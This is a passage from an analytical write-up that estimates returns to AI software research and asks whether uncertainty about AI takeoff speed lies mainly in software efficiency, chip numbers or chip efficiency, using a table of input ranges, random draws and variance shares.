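| Elasticity between tasks, *σ* | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth, *s* | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Growth of time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |

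Dividing a growth rate of 0.92 log points a year by one of 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep up the pace. The capability returns are 3.45, so each doubling also cuts the share of tasks left to people by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling on research about 11-fold.

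Tadepalli then drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times. In 95% of the draws, the efficiency returns lay between 0.45 and 2.52, while the capability returns ranged more widely, from 0.60 to 8.22. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, only the capability returns did in 37%, only the efficiency returns did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws, so it is the more likely obstacle.

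The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. The evidence is weak. For example, he fitted the tail index to only 15 METR tasks, those that take people more than four hours. Including tasks of more than one hour lowers the index from 1.31 to 0.52.

The last column of the table shows how much of the variance would disappear, on average, if somebody learned one input exactly:

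*share removed = 1 − (average variance left after learning the input) ÷ (variance before)*

An explosion occurs in 49% of draws, so the variance of the outcome is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. Learning the growth of efficiency would remove about 45% of that variance, leaving about 0.14, the variance of an event with a 16% or 84% chance. Learning all five other inputs together would remove only 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how efficiency growth combines with the other inputs, so removing it would require learning both.

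When the simulated draws are ranked by how fast efficiency grew, an explosion occurred in none of the slowest fifth and in 85% of the fastest fifth.

Errors in the tail index or the elasticity matter less, because the capability returns are further above 1. Setting *σ* to zero lowers them from 3.45 to about 1.35, and setting *k* to its lowest value has almost the same effect. Making both changes brings them below 1, to about 0.5. The efficiency returns, by contrast, drop below 1 if efficiency grows just 7% more slowly than the central estimate.

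The efficiency returns also depend heavily on the choice of source. Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth. Used alone, the estimate from inference prices gives returns of 1.36, the one from language models 1.15, the one from image recognition 1.07, and the 9% estimate only 0.10. His range for efficiency growth leaves out these differences, so a range that included them would probably give this input an even larger share of the uncertainty.

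The 45% is therefore good evidence that efficiency growth is the most important unknown within the software route. It can't show that software is more uncertain than hardware, because the model holds the stock of chips fixed, so chips can't account for any of the variance in its results. The model also leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which is one of the main ways hardware could limit software.

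The model's outcome, whether progress would eventually keep accelerating, also differs from a fast takeoff. A fast takeoff needs five to seven doublings of software efficiency within a year, and a large enough initial speed-up could produce them even with returns below 1.

### Ranges for all three quantities

Comparing software with hardware requires letting all three quantities vary. The illustrative table below uses figures for a single laboratory where possible. The low and high values are not equally likely, and no one has estimated how probable each range is.

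| Gain in OOMs | A month | A year | A decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 0–0.9 | 0.5–1.4 | 0.9–5 |
| Efficiency of chips | About 0 | 0.1–1 | 1.2–6 |
| Efficiency of software | 0–1.5 | 0–5 | 0.4–16 |

The high values for the number of chips over a month and a year assume that the laboratory moves its whole fleet to one training run. The low value for a year assumes that the fleet triples but the laboratory moves no chips from other work to the run. For a decade, the low value assumes that world chip production stays flat, and the high value is Forethought's rough limit for Earth.

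The low values for chip efficiency continue recent trends. The high one-year value assumes that AI finishes a chip design ten times as efficient on the first day and that the laboratory replaces all its chips with the new ones. The high ten-year value is close to the physical limit for computers that erase information, and reaching it would require a successor to current chip technology.

The low values for software use the 9% annual rate. The high value for a month is a single improvement to an existing model, equivalent to using 30 times as much training compute. The figure of five OOMs in a year is a gain that Davidson gives a 10–40% chance, and 16 OOMs is the highest estimate of the total room for improvement.

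Software has the widest range in every column. Because OOMs add, the variances of the three gains also add if the gains are independent. If every value within a range is also equally likely, each gain's variance is proportional to the square of its range's width, and software accounts for about 94% of the total variance over a year. Software would still account for almost 80% if its high value were 2.5 OOMs instead of 5.

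These percentages make the comparison look more precise than it is, and the gains are not fully independent, since more chips allow more experiments. Much of the range for the number of chips comes from the laboratory's choice of whether to stop serving users. The laboratory knows how many chips it has, but it can't choose how much its algorithms will improve. An outside forecaster may be unsure about both, but further research could mainly reduce the uncertainty about software.

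### When software would not come first

The ranking for a month would change if the laboratory could take over the world's AI chips, for example with a government's help. The high value for the number of chips would rise to 1.9 OOMs. Compute would then account for about 62% of the variance, and its uncertainty would be mostly political.

Compute could also be the most uncertain of the three if powerful AI turns out to be easy to develop, as it does in most of Davidson's simulated takeoffs of under a year. The speed of takeoff would then depend mainly on how fast developers could increase spending on a single training run, though they have less room to increase it now than they did in 2023.

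Over one year, the ranking depends most on whether useful experiments must grow along with the leading models. If they must, and extra researchers can't replace larger experiments, software can't improve faster than it does now while chips are fixed. The range for software improvement over the year would shrink from 0–5 OOMs to about 0–0.6, and software's share of the variance would fall from 94% to about 18%. The two kinds of hardware gain would then matter more, and extra chips would also determine how fast software could improve.

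Chan and colleagues say the evidence doesn't yet show whether experiments need to grow in this way, which adds to the uncertainty about software. If the narrow and wide ranges are equally likely, not knowing which one applies makes the variance of software's gain slightly larger than it would be with the wide range alone.

Over a decade, manufacturing delays no longer limit the number or efficiency of chips very much, so the ranking depends on how much software can still improve. If Cannell is right that human learning is already close to the best possible, software might improve by only about 4 OOMs. With a range of 0.4 to 4 OOMs, it would account for about a quarter of the variance, less than either of the other two. The main unknowns would then be whether engineers could replace present chip technology and how soon robots could build factories.

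The case for chip production gets stronger over still longer periods. Multiplying *p*(1 − *p*) for each loop by the square of its room for improvement gives 36 for software, about 8 for chip technology and 4 for chip production on Earth. If industry could expand into space and capture all the sun's energy, the figure for chip production would rise to about 31, close to software's. The calculation is very crude, because a loop that accelerates may still stop well short of its limits. But it suggests that software's lead comes partly from looking only a few years ahead.

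All of these rankings concern how much effective compute will grow. Takeoff speed is also uncertain because the effective compute gap, which is not one of the three quantities, could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 8 OOMs.
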